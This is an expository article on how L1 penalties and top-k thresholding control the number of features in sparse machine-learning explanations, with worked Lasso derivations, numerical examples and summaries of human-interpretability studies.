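# Controlling how many features an explanation uses: L1 penalties, top-k thresholding and the mismatch between them

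## What a sparse explanation is and why its length matters

Machine-learning models often combine their inputs in ways too complicated for a person to follow. Explanation methods try to describe what a model does more simply, often as a list of features, each with a weight that gives the size and direction of its influence. A feature can be an input variable, a word, a region of an image, a concept such as "sofa", or a unit inside a neural network. An explanation is sparse when most of the available features have a weight of zero, which leaves a short list to read.

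Developers have two main ways to keep the list short. They can penalize the size of the weights and tune the penalty's strength until the list looks about right, or they can fix the number of features in advance.

### A loan explained by two facts

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) use the example of a model that offers a loan applicant an interest rate of 8%. The model works from yes-or-no facts about the applicant, coded +1 for yes and −1 for no. The explanation uses two of these facts, "debt is at most 30% of income", with a weight of −0.03, and "credit history of at least ten years", with a weight of −0.11. The applicant meets the first condition but not the second, so the contributions are −0.03 and +0.11, which add up to 0.08. Low debt lowered the rate by three percentage points and a short credit history raised it by eleven. A list of the two facts without their contributions would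 not show that they had opposite effects.

Suppose the file holds six facts in all, the other four being account age, citizenship, income and length of employment. The explanation is then a vector with six entries:

w = (0, 0, 0, −0.03, −0.11, 0)

A feature is active if its entry is not zero. The set of active features, here the debt ratio and the credit history, is called the support. The number of active features is the L0 count, ‖w‖₀, which is 2 here. The L1 norm, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, here 0.03 + 0.11 = 0.14.

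The two weights reproduce the model's output exactly for this applicant, but an explanation should also hold for similar applicants. Fidelity is how closely the explanation reproduces the model's output. To measure it, Koriche and colleagues generate altered versions of the applicant by flipping some of the facts, with small changes more likely than large ones, and run the model on each. If the debt ratio rose above 30%, the explanation would give a rate of 3 + 11 = 14%. If the model's output were 12%, the explanation would be two points off. The fidelity error, E(w) below, is the average squared gap over many altered applicants, up to a constant factor.

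### Penalising the weights or limiting their number

Both ways of controlling length start from this error.

| Control | Problem to solve | What the developer sets |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | minimise E(w) + λ‖w‖₁ | the penalty strength, λ |
| Fixed count | minimise E(w) subject to ‖w‖₀ ≤ k | the budget, k |

Fixing the number of features directly limits the length of an explanation, but finding the best set of that size is hard. With 100 features and a budget of 10, there are about 17 trillion possible supports, or sets of selected features. The problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The count also provides no useful gradient for an optimiser, since it stays at 1 as a single weight falls from 5 to 0.001 and drops to 0 only when the weight reaches zero.

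The L1 norm is convex and changes gradually as a weight approaches zero. When the error is also convex, as squared error is for a linear explanation, every local minimum of the penalised objective is a global one, so an algorithm can find it by descent without searching through sets of nonzero weights. The penalty also sets many weights to exactly zero, because it pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) presents this kind of substitution, known as convex relaxation, as a way to make intractable problems solvable.

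As p shrinks towards zero, every nonzero term in the sum of |wᵢ|ᵖ over all the features approaches 1, so the sum approaches the L0 count. The L1 norm is chosen because p = 1 is the smallest value for which the sum is convex. Tillmann, Bienstock and colleagues (2021), in *Cardinality Minimization, Constraints, and Regularization*, describe it as the "closest" convex norm to the count. Regression with an L1 penalty is called the Lasso, and *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) describes it as a tractable surrogate for choosing the best subset of variables. The penalty also pulls the surviving weights towards zero, an effect called shrinkage, whereas best subset selection leaves them at full size.

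Penalising the feature count itself makes the computation harder and still cannot produce the best solution for every budget. Tillmann and colleagues give a small regression with two features in which the lowest possible squared error is 1 with no features, 0.8 with one and 0 with both. For the one-feature solution to minimise error plus penalty, the penalty per feature would have to be at most 0.2, or using no features would give a lower total, and at least 0.8, or using both would. No penalty satisfies both conditions, but limiting the regression to one feature selects that solution directly.

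### What "k features" counts

A limit of ten features means different things depending on which vector has the zeros in it.

In the loan example, the vector explains one prediction. LIME, a widely used method that fits a small linear model around a single input, produces explanations of this type. With a budget of ten, each applicant gets a list of at most ten facts, and the list may differ from one applicant to the next.

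Other methods fit one set of weights for a whole class. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explain an image classifier's "bedroom" label by a weighted sum of 37 visual concepts, beginning with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky. They fit such weights using a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which predicts the classifier's output from the objects in the picture. The weights are the same for every image, but only concepts present in an image add to its score, so the list for one image can be much shorter than the list for the class. A limit of ten concepts per class means that the explanations for all images in that class can use only those ten. This limit matters because a classifier with enough concepts can pick up information that has little to do with what the concepts mean.

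Sparsity can also apply to activations, which measure how strongly each unit responds to an input. In dictionary learning, as Tillmann and colleagues describe it, an algorithm learns a large collection of patterns from data and approximates each input as a combination of a few of them. Sparse autoencoders do something similar with the internal activations of another neural network, representing them with a few units, called latents, from a large hidden layer. A limit of ten then means ten active latents per input. Different inputs can use different latents, and the full dictionary can contain many thousands. The error being minimised is also different, because the autoencoder reconstructs a vector of activations rather than a final prediction.

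So a class with ten active weights is simpler than an input with ten active latents. The ten weights are all there is to learn about the class, while understanding the autoencoder requires interpreting its entire dictionary.

### How much length people can handle

The usual argument for short explanations comes from psychology. Koriche and colleagues cite the classic finding that people hold about seven items in short-term memory, and later work estimating that they can process four or five interacting variables. These findings make a small limit on the number of features plausible, but the evidence is indirect because explanations stay on the screen while people use them. Several groups have varied the length of explanations directly.

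In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of if-then rules, 2, 5 or 10 lines long, about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted the system's recommendation from the rules, checked a recommendation against them, or worked out whether a changed input would alter the answer. The researchers recruited 150 people for each domain's length experiment and kept 59 in one and 69 in the other, mostly after excluding those who failed the practice questions. Longer rule sets added about 10 seconds to response times, an increase that was statistically significant in one of the two domains. Newly defined concepts added around 20 seconds. Length had no significant effect on accuracy, but the instructions put accuracy before speed, and Lage and colleagues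 suspect that participants therefore responded to difficulty by slowing down rather than making more errors.

Ramaswamy and colleagues studied weighted lists of concepts, which are closer to the explanations discussed here. They showed 125 participants images with explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or example images and no concepts. In the concept conditions, participants marked which concepts were present and then guessed which of four classes the model had predicted.

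| Concepts shown | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's class guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |

Some of the extra time comes from the task itself, since participants had to judge every concept. The drop in recognition is more informative. But the last column barely changes, and the people who saw only example images scored 60.0% in 11.6 seconds. When Ramaswamy and colleagues also told participants how often explanations of each length matched the model, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. The paper recommends using fewer than 32, whereas existing methods use between 112 and 1,197. That recommendation is based on recognition and preference, not on evidence that people predict the model better with fewer concepts.

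Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did find an effect on how well people predict a model's output. In four experiments, they showed a total of 3,800 participants a model of New York apartment prices that used either two features or eight, with its weights visible or hidden. All the versions predicted the same rounded prices for typical apartments, so any difference came from the presentation. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions, and in the first two experiments people who saw all eight weights were the worst. But seeing the two-feature model with its weights did not lead people to follow good predictions more closely. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights were also less likely to correct an inflated price for an unusual apartment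 with one bedroom and three bathrooms. That gap essentially disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out the unusual layout, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from it.

An explanation can also be too short. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a model that selects a chosen share of the words in a film review, from 10% to 50%, and asked people to judge the review's sentiment from those words alone. At 10%, accuracy was 0.61, slightly below the 0.63 for randomly chosen words. The selected words did better at greater lengths, and the gains levelled off at around 40% of the text. This result, though from one dataset and one model, is evidence against the assumption that the shortest sufficient selection is the most useful to a person. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports,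 by contrast, that for language models answering questions about a passage, listing the single most important feature made the model's behaviour easier to predict, and adding a second and third brought no further gain.

It is hard to derive a universal k from these studies because they measure length in different units (rule lines, apartment attributes, visual concepts, words) and involve different tasks. They do support choosing a length to suit the task and the audience, which requires a method that can produce an explanation of the chosen length.

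### Comparing methods at equal length

Researchers need to know how many features an explanation uses even when nobody will read it. Every explanation with at most five features also satisfies a limit of ten, so the best achievable error can only fall or stay the same as the limit rises. A method that uses more features may therefore have higher fidelity without being better at choosing them. To account for this, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which compares methods for describing individual neurons in vision models, defines length as the number of distinct concepts in a description and compares one-concept descriptions separately from longer ones.

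Koriche and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared their method with LIME and another explainer, MAPLE. LIME kept to the budget, but MAPLE consistently exceeded it. Even at equal length, the comparison with LIME was not entirely fair, because their method must match the model's output exactly at the input it explains and LIME does not have to. They attribute LIME's occasionally lower fidelity error to that freedom.

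### A penalty on size, a question about number

An L1 penalty controls the total magnitude of the weights, so it doesn't set the number of features, which is what readers and researchers ask for. The loan explanation has two active features and an L1 norm of 0.14. A single feature with a weight of 0.14 would incur the same penalty, and so would fourteen features with weights of 0.01. Tillmann and colleagues note that, for least-squares problems, penalising the L1 norm is equivalent to capping it when the two parameters match, and that the matching values depend on the data and are generally unknown in advance. But the cap also limits only the sum of the absolute weights. If someone asks for the five main reasons behind a loan decision, the explanation for one applicant can have three features and the next can have twelve, even with the same λ.

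## Why a penalty strength does not fix the number of active features

An L1 penalty applies the same λ to every feature, and a feature becomes active only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh that penalty. The number of active features depends on the prediction, the units, the sample, the correlations between features and the precision of the solver. The effect is easiest to derive for features that do not overlap, because the Lasso then has an explicit solution.

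### Soft thresholding

Suppose an explanation method runs a model on n inputs. Let y be the vector of the model's outputs and xⱼ the vector of values that feature j takes on those inputs. The Lasso chooses the weights that minimise

½‖y − Σ wⱼxⱼ‖² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

Assume that all the vectors have mean zero, that each xⱼ has length 1 and that no two features are correlated. Without the penalty, the best weight for feature j is then zⱼ = xⱼᵀy, whatever weights the other features have. Expanding the square gives

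constant + Σ [½(wⱼ − zⱼ)² + λ|wⱼ|]

Each weight appears in its own term, so the method can choose the weights one at a time. Take a positive zⱼ. Raising wⱼ from zero by a tiny amount ε lowers the squared term by about zⱼε and raises the penalty by λε. If zⱼ is at most λ, the change is not worth making and the weight stays at zero. If zⱼ is larger than λ, the weight should rise until the marginal gain, zⱼ − wⱼ, has fallen to λ, which happens at wⱼ = zⱼ − λ. Negative coefficients work the same way with the signs reversed, so in general

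wⱼ = sign(zⱼ) × max(|zⱼ| − λ, 0)

This operation, soft thresholding, subtracts λ from every coefficient's magnitude and sets to zero any that would become negative. The L0 count is therefore the number of unpenalised coefficients with a magnitude greater than λ.

To get exactly k features, λ must be smaller than the kth largest magnitude and at least as large as the (k + 1)th. *Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) reaches the same result from an algorithm that adds features one at a time. For uncorrelated features, the algorithm's solution after k steps is soft thresholding with the (k + 1)th largest magnitude as the threshold. The data therefore determine both ends of the usable range for λ. If the kth and (k + 1)th magnitudes are equal, the range is empty and no λ gives k features.

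### Two predictions, one penalty

Consider two predictions, A and B, each with six candidate features.

| Prediction | Unpenalised coefficients | Weights at λ = 0.3 | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.60, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.05, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.45, 0.42, 0.40, 0.38, 0.36, 0.02 | 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0 | 5 |

Prediction A depends mainly on two features, while prediction B depends about equally on five. Under the same penalty, A's explanation uses three features and B's uses five, even though B's has the smaller L1 norm (0.51 versus 0.95).

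No other value of λ gives three features for both. A has exactly three when λ is at least 0.20 and below 0.35. B has exactly three only when λ is at least 0.38 and below 0.40, and in that range A has two.

The penalty also shrinks every surviving weight in the table by 0.3, which is a third of A's largest weight but six-sevenths of its third largest. A's first feature had about 2.6 times the weight of its third before the penalty and has twelve times the weight afterwards. The penalty has therefore changed the apparent relative importance of the features as well as their number.

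Length and shrinkage are also tied together, since λ controls both. At λ = 0.39, B has the requested three features, but their weights are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 instead of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.40. (Keeping the three largest coefficients and deleting the rest would avoid this shrinkage, though that has problems of its own.)

Guestrin's (2021) Stanford lecture slides, *Lasso Regression*, give a larger example, in which 160 of 4,096 true coefficients are nonzero. The L1 solution has 1,024 nonzero coefficients, more than six times the true number, and a mean squared error of 0.0072. Refitting those 1,024 coefficients without the penalty cuts the error to about 0.00003, so most of the original error came from shrinkage. Refitting corrects the weights but does not reduce the number of nonzero coefficients.

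### Units and the largest useful penalty

The effect of a given penalty strength λ depends on the units of the output. The loan explanation had weights of −0.03 for low debt and −0.11 for a long credit history, with the interest rate written as a fraction. If these are unpenalised coefficients of uncorrelated, normalised features, a λ of 0.05 sets the debt weight to zero and shrinks the credit history weight to −0.06. If the developer writes the rate in percentage points instead, the coefficients become −3 and −11, and the same λ leaves both almost unchanged.

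A feature's units matter too. Suppose the developer converts an applicant's income from thousands of dollars to dollars. The values become a thousand times larger, so a weight a thousand times smaller has the same effect on the prediction. The L1 penalty on that weight is also a thousand times smaller, which makes income much more likely to stay in the explanation. Efron and colleagues avoid this by standardising every feature to mean zero and length 1 before fitting.

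A natural way to account for the output's units is to express λ as a fraction of the largest useful penalty. El Ghaoui, Viallon and Rabbani (2010), in *Safe Feature Elimination for the LASSO and Sparse Supervised Learning Problems*, show that every weight is zero once λ reaches the largest value of |xⱼᵀy|, which they call λmax. λmax is 0.90 for A and 0.45 for B. A fixed λ of 0.5 would give A two features and B none.

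Setting λ as a fraction of λmax prevents the empty explanation but still doesn't fix the number of features. A has three features when λ is between about 22% and 39% of its λmax, and B has three when λ is between about 84% and 89% of its own. These ranges are even further apart than before. Rescaling removes the difference in overall size between the two sets of coefficients, but the counts still differ because the coefficients are distributed differently.

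El Ghaoui and colleagues wanted word lists short enough for a person to read. From a collection of a million medical abstracts and 127,025 words, they aimed to find about 100 words that predict whether a given term appears in an abstract. They could not work out the right penalty strength from that target alone, so they solved the problem at different strengths and chose one that produced roughly 100 words. For that collection, it was 4% of λmax.

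### Sample size and noise

The derivation above sums the squared errors over all inputs. Other formulations average them, and the same λ then has a different effect. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011), for example, takes the average, so a feature becomes active when its inner product with the remaining error reaches nλ rather than λ, where n is the number of observations.

Whether the error is summed or averaged over inputs matters when the number of inputs changes. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and scaled so that their squares average 1. With a summed error, the threshold on the coefficients is λ/n, where n is the number of inputs. A λ of 300 gives a threshold of 0.3 with 1,000 inputs and 0.06 with 5,000, so the explanation of A grows from three features to five because the developer collected more data. With an averaged error, the threshold doesn't depend on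 the number of inputs.

But averaging does not remove sampling noise. Methods that explain a prediction by running the model on randomly altered inputs get slightly different coefficients each time. Suppose 100 irrelevant features have true coefficients of zero, but sampling gives their estimates a standard deviation of 0.15. If the errors are normally distributed, about 4.6% of the estimates will exceed a threshold of 0.3 in absolute value, adding four or five spurious features to the explanation on average. Using four times as many inputs would halve the standard deviation and leave almost none of the irrelevant features active. The λ that gives ten features in a quick run may therefore give six in a longer one.

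### Correlated features

Real features usually overlap. Two words may often occur together in reviews, and neighbouring image regions often belong to the same object. The Lasso solution then has no simple formula, but it must still satisfy a condition that Mairal and Yu (2012) give in *Complexity Analysis of the Lasso Regularization Path*. Let r = y − Σ wⱼxⱼ be the residual, the part of the output that the explanation does not account for. For every active feature, xⱼᵀr equals λ times the sign of its weight, and for every inactive feature, the magnitude of xⱼᵀr is at most λ.

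Whether a feature is active thus depends on what the other features have already explained. For example, if two normalised features have xᵀy equal to 0.9 and 0.8 and are uncorrelated, the second becomes active as soon as λ drops below 0.8. If their correlation is instead 0.8, the first feature enters at λ = 0.9 with a weight of 0.9 − λ and explains much of what the second could have contributed. The second feature's inner product with the residual is then 0.8 − 0.8(0.9 − λ), so it becomes active only when λ drops below 0.4. At λ = 0.5, the explanation therefore has two features in the uncorrelated case and one in the correlated case, although each feature alone predicts the output equally well in both.

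Guestrin warns that when several features are highly correlated, the Lasso tends to choose among them arbitrarily. If a model relies on a group of near-duplicate features, a short list may include only one of them, with no indication that the others were almost as good.

Correlation can also make the count fall when λ falls. With uncorrelated features, lowering λ can only add features. Mairal and Yu give a recipe for building problems where this fails, and a small case of it needs only two features. Let y = (1, 1), x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.5, 0.25), without normalising or centring them. The solutions along the regularisation path are:

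| Penalty strength | w₁ | w₂ | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| between 0.5 and 1 | positive | 0 | 1 |
| between 0.33 and 0.5 | positive | positive | 2 |
| between 0.077 and 0.33 | 0 | positive | 1 |
| below 0.077 | negative | positive | 2 |

Only x₂ can reproduce the second entry of y, and an exact match requires a weight of 4. That weight contributes 2 to the first entry, where the target is 1, so x₁ must end with a weight of −1 to cancel the excess. But x₁ enters first, with a positive weight. Although x₂ alone would fit y better, x₁ is longer and so has the larger inner product with y, 1 against 0.75. As λ decreases, the weight of x₁ falls to zero, stays there over a range of λ, and then becomes negative. Two separate ranges of λ therefore have one active feature, x₁ in the first and x₂ in the second.

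This example depends on the features having different lengths. If the features are normalised, one can leave the path only when there are at least three, but this does happen in ordinary data. Efron and colleagues studied 442 diabetes patients, using ten variables such as age, body mass index and blood measurements to predict how far the disease had progressed a year later.

The least angle regression algorithm starts with every weight at zero and moves the fit towards the feature most correlated with the output. When a second feature becomes equally correlated with the residual, the fit moves in a direction that makes equal angles with both, and so on. *New explanations and inference for least angle regression* (2026) proves that a feature stays active once it has become active in this procedure, so activating ten features takes ten steps.

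The Lasso also requires each weight to have the same sign as its feature's correlation with the residual. When a weight reaches zero and is about to change sign, the algorithm has to drop the feature. *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* (2007) describes the same modification. In the diabetes data, one feature was dropped, a blood measurement that left after all ten variables had become active and returned a step later. The count therefore went from ten to nine and back to ten, and the full path took 12 steps. When Efron and colleagues added squares and interactions to make 64 variables, the Lasso took 103 steps and unmodified least angle regression took 64. In simulations based on those 64 variables, the Lasso had an average of 35.83 active features after 40 steps.

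Mairal and Yu prove that the path can be far more complicated than this. Every weight is a linear function of λ until the support or the sign of a weight changes, so the path consists of straight segments. With p features there can be as many as (3ᵖ + 1)/2 segments, or 88,574 for eleven features, and their construction reaches this maximum.

Tiny changes to the data can greatly shorten such paths, though. In *The Well Tempered Lasso*, Li and Singer (2018) took Mairal and Yu's ten-feature problem, whose path has 29,525 segments, and added random noise with a standard deviation of one ten-billionth to each entry of the data. The average number of segments fell to 268. In a realistic problem, predicting a pixel in a handwritten digit from the surrounding pixels, the number of segments grew barely faster than the number of features. A developer is therefore unlikely to meet an exponentially long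 path. The diabetes data are better evidence of what to expect. A few features leave and return, so a small reduction in λ occasionally shortens the list.

### Why bounding the L1 norm does not help

Efron and colleagues define the Lasso by a bound t on the L1 norm instead of a penalty with strength λ. The two forms are equivalent for matching values of t and λ, so the bound does not fix the number of active features either.

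The bound t that matches a given penalty strength λ is the L1 norm of the solution for that λ. If other weights had a smaller error and an L1 norm no larger than t, they would also have a smaller penalised objective, and the original weights would not have been the solution. The same weights therefore solve both problems, so the bound fixes the number of active features no better than the penalty does.

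In the example, A has exactly three features when its L1 norm is above 0.80 and at most 1.25. B has exactly three when its norm is above 0.07 and at most 0.13. A bound of 1 would give three features for A and five for B, just as λ = 0.3 did. In the diabetes study, a bound of 1,000 leaves four variables active, and a bound of 3,460 removes the constraint. Those figures depend on the study's units, so they can't be used to choose a bound for another study.

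Loosening the bound on the L1 norm can even remove a feature. In the two-feature example above, the norm rises continuously as λ falls, from 0.5 when the second feature enters to 1.33 when the first one leaves. It then keeps rising, to about 2.15, with only the second feature active. Raising the bound from 1 to 2 would therefore reduce the number of active features from two to one.

### How solver precision changes the count

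Even with the data and λ fixed, the reported count can depend on when the solver stops. Some solvers set weights to exactly zero. Others, including the interior-point solver that El Ghaoui and colleagues tested, return many small nonzero values, so the user needs a rule for which ones count as zero.

One such rule uses the optimality condition from the earlier discussion of correlated features, that |xⱼᵀr| equals λ for every active feature. The rule sets a weight to zero if |xⱼᵀr| is at most 0.9999λ. This works if the solution is very precise. If the solution is only approximate, |xⱼᵀr| can be more than 0.01% below λ for a feature that should be active, and the rule may then delete a weight that is far from zero.

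El Ghaoui and colleagues tested the rule on *New York Times* headlines from 1985, with 38,377 candidate words and "China" as the topic. They set λ to a thousandth of λmax and varied the solver's tolerance, which limits how far the objective may be from its minimum. The rule gave 1,758 active features with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 2,357 with 10⁻⁸, so the looser setting missed about a quarter of them. In their experiments, tightening the tolerance this much increased computing time by 50–100%. They also proposed a rule that deletes the smallest weights as long as the objective stays within a chosen limit, and found it less sensitive to the tolerance.

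The errors were largest at low penalty strengths, where thousands of features were active. An explanation with ten features is likely to be less affected, but even then a good objective value does not guarantee the right count. Mairal and Yu show that the exact solution for one λ has an objective value within 1% of the minimum for every penalty up to 10% weaker. For prediction B, the solution has three features at λ = 0.39 and five at λ = 0.351. If the six features reproduce the output exactly, the three-feature solution's objective value at λ = 0.351 is only 0.7% above the minimum. A solver that stops within 1% of the minimum could therefore return either solution.

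### Right on average or right every time

Developers often use one penalty strength for many explanations and can tune it until the average number of features is what they want. At a penalty strength of λ = 0.37, the explanation for prediction A has two features and the explanation for B has four. The average is three, but neither explanation has three features.

The same distinction applies to repeated explanations of a single prediction. Suppose random sampling adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to B's coefficients. At λ = 0.39, in the middle of the range that gives three features without noise, runs produce an average of 2.9 features. But only about 39% of runs produce exactly three, while 27% produce two and 23% produce four.

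At a fixed penalty, the average number of active features in a Lasso solution equals the model's degrees of freedom, which measure how closely its fitted values follow the noise in the data. The degrees of freedom are defined as the sum of the covariances between each fitted value and the corresponding observation, divided by the noise variance. Efron and colleagues noticed in experiments that the number of active features was close to the degrees of freedom, but had no proof. *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* (2007) proves that this count is an unbiased estimate, and *The degrees of freedom of the Lasso for general design matrix* (2011) extends the result to problems with more features than observations.

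"Unbiased" means that, for a fixed λ, the count would equal the degrees of freedom on average if the noise were redrawn many times, though it would vary from one sample to the next. This is useful for estimating how well a model will predict. An average can also be the right target when a developer wants to limit the total storage or review time for thousands of explanations. But a loan applicant who asks for three reasons receives only one explanation. To give every applicant three, the developer has to choose λ separately for each prediction or limit the count directly.

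## What keeping the k largest weights does, and when it misleads

Top-k thresholding leaves the k weights with the largest magnitudes unchanged and sets the others to zero. If the original fit has at least k nonzero weights, the result has exactly k features, with no penalty strength to tune. But the largest weights do not always belong to the features that best reproduce the model's output.

### Why it works for uncorrelated features

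Take features with mean zero and length 1 that are uncorrelated with one another, and let zⱼ = xⱼᵀy be the unpenalised coefficient of feature j, as in the derivation of soft thresholding. For any weights w, the squared error is

‖y − Σ wⱼxⱼ‖² = ‖y‖² − Σ zⱼ² + Σ (wⱼ − zⱼ)²

The first two terms are the error of the full fit, and the weights do not affect them. In the last sum, an active feature adds nothing if wⱼ = zⱼ, and an inactive feature adds zⱼ². The best fit with k features therefore keeps the k coefficients zⱼ with the largest magnitudes at their full values. Its error exceeds that of the full fit by the sum of the squared discarded coefficients.

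The squares of prediction A's six coefficients add up to 1.345, and the three smallest (0.20, 0.10 and 0.05) account for 0.0525 of that, so keeping three features loses about 4% of the fit from all six. For prediction B, the squares add up to 0.813 and the three smallest coefficients (0.38, 0.36 and 0.02) account for 0.274, so keeping three features loses 34%. Both explanations are the best possible with three features, but B would need five to get the loss below 4%. A reader who sees the two lists can't see this difference unless the lost share appears next to each list.

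Keeping only the k largest weights loses more of the fit as influence spreads over more features. Suppose one feature has a coefficient of 0.5 and a hundred others have 0.1 each. The hundred make up 80% of the squared total, but keeping the ten largest weights retains only nine of them and loses 73% of the fit. An L1 penalty with a λ of 0.1 removes all hundred.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for the L1 objective in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. They treat a language model's internal activation as one stable direction, such as a response to the word "wait", plus a random component spread over many other directions. If the spread component has an average squared length of 1 and the soft threshold is 0.2, their bound implies that on average at most 5.4% of that component remains when it covers 100 directions, and less than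 0.01% when it covers 400. The setting is idealised because the directions are orthonormal and can represent the whole activation, so the penalty alone causes the loss. They also prove an analogous theorem for top-k selection.

### Running an L1 fit first

Soft thresholding subtracts the same λ from every magnitude, so it cannot put a smaller coefficient above a larger one. For uncorrelated features, an L1 fit followed by top-k thresholding thus picks the same features as top-k thresholding alone, provided at least k features survive the penalty. The weights are different, though. Here are three ways to get a three-feature explanation of B:

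| Method | Weights | Fit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Top-3 alone | 0.45, 0.42, 0.40 | 34% |
| Lasso with λ = 0.3, then top-3 | 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 | 67% |
| Lasso with λ = 0.39 | 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 90% |

All three methods choose the same features. The Lasso alone does worst because its penalty has to be strong enough to remove the fourth and fifth features, whose weights are nearly as large as the third's, and a penalty that strong also shrinks the weights it keeps. Using a weaker penalty and then keeping only the three largest weights avoids some of that shrinkage.

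### Duplicated features

Now let x₁ and x₂ be identical and x₃ independent of them, all with variance 1, and let the model's output be x₁ + 0.6x₃. The output then has variance 1.36. x₁ alone explains 74% of it (1/1.36) and x₃ alone explains 26% (0.36/1.36), so the best one-feature explanation uses x₁ or its copy, x₂.

Suppose the explanation method uses ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. The predictions depend on w₁ and w₂ only through their sum, and for a given sum the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal. With a small penalty, the fitted weights are therefore close to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Top-1 thresholding picks x₃ and explains 26% of the variance instead of 74%. With ten copies of x₁, each would get a weight of about 0.1, and a feature with a weight of 0.15 would outrank all of them while explaining about 2% of the variance.

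The Lasso has a different problem, because its penalty doesn't depend on how w₁ and w₂ split a positive total. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, note that the Lasso solution is unique when the features are in "general position", a condition that continuous features almost always meet. Exact duplicates violate it, and they arise easily with yes-or-no features, for example when two words always appear together in the sampled texts. A solver that starts from zero and updates one weight at a time, beginning with x₁, gives x₁ the whole total and x₂ nothing, so top-1 picks x₁. If a solver instead splits the total equally and λ is small, top-1 picks x₃ again.

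No amount of data can show which of the duplicates matters. The weights (1, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1, 0.6) give the same output for every input. Meinshausen and Yu (2009) point out in *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* that two equally sparse weight vectors that fit identically cannot be told apart. If the explained model uses only x₁, an explanation that names x₂ reproduces its outputs perfectly but is wrong about how the model works.

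Scoring each feature separately can still pick the wrong set. If we score features by their covariance with the output, x₁ and x₂ each score 1 and x₃ scores 0.6, so top-1 is now right. But top-2 picks x₁ and its copy x₂, which together explain 74% of the output's variance, whereas x₁ and x₃ explain all of it. When features are correlated, finding the best k requires comparing whole sets of features.

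### Contributions that cancel

With correlated features, the squared weights also stop measuring what the cut loses. If the original weights are a least-squares fit, deleting a set of features without changing the other weights raises the squared error by

‖Σ wⱼxⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the deleted features. For uncorrelated features of length 1, this is the sum of squares from before. For the two duplicates with weights of 0.5, the deleted variance is 1, twice what the squared weights suggest.

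When features have opposing effects, keeping only the largest weights can be worse than having no explanation. Suppose the output is −0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃, where each feature has variance 1, x₁ has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the others, and x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.64. Most of the contributions cancel, so the output variance is only 0.22. Top-1 thresholding keeps −0.6x₁ and deletes the terms that were cancelling it. The resulting error is 0.82, almost four times the error from predicting the average output every time. Pruning can similarly change the decision of a classifier that adds up many small concept weights.

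### What to rank by

Top-k thresholding needs a number for each feature, and the choice of number can change the list.

The proof above assumed features of equal length. Suppose a linear explanation of an interest rate has weights of −0.05 percentage points per thousand dollars of income and −0.4 per year of employment. Employment has the larger weight in absolute value. But if the standard deviation is $40,000 for income and three years for employment, an increase of one standard deviation lowers the rate by 2 points for income and 1.2 for employment. Standardising the features before fitting, or multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation afterwards, puts income first. For uncorrelated features, keeping the top k in this ranking loses the least fit over the whole sample.

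Explaining a single prediction may require ranking features by their contributions, weight times value, instead of by weight alone. For an applicant with an income of 20 thousand dollars and ten years of employment, income contributes −1 point and employment −4, so employment ranks first again. If the average applicant earns 60 thousand and has worked for eight years, the contributions relative to that average are +2 for income and −0.8 for employment. Income now ranks first, and it raises the rate instead of lowering it. Comparing with the average is better if the applicant wants to know why their rate is unusually high.

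The coding of yes-or-no features matters for the same reason. In the earlier loan example, the facts were coded as +1 or −1, so a weight and its contribution had the same magnitude. If features are coded as 1 or 0 instead, an absent feature contributes nothing, however large its weight. Ranking the "bedroom" concepts by weight could then give one of the k places to "coffee table" for a picture that has no coffee table.

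The first three "bedroom" weights also show the effect of signs. The two largest by magnitude are the bed (+4.2) and the coffee table (−1.5), while the two largest by signed value are the bed and the sky (+1.3). In a picture containing all three, they add 4.0 to the score. The two chosen by magnitude add up to 2.7, and the two chosen by signed value add up to 5.5. A signed list is fine for showing the evidence in favour of a label, but it leaves out the evidence against it.

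A feature's score need not come from a fitted explanation. Ma and colleagues looked for sparse autoencoder latents that researchers might take to represent reasoning. They ranked latents by how much more strongly each one activated on reasoning text than on other text, relative to the variation within each kind of text, and kept the top 100. Inserting a few words or word fragments associated with these latents into text without reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of them across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. The ranking had found latents that distinguish the two kinds of text, often by their vocabulary.

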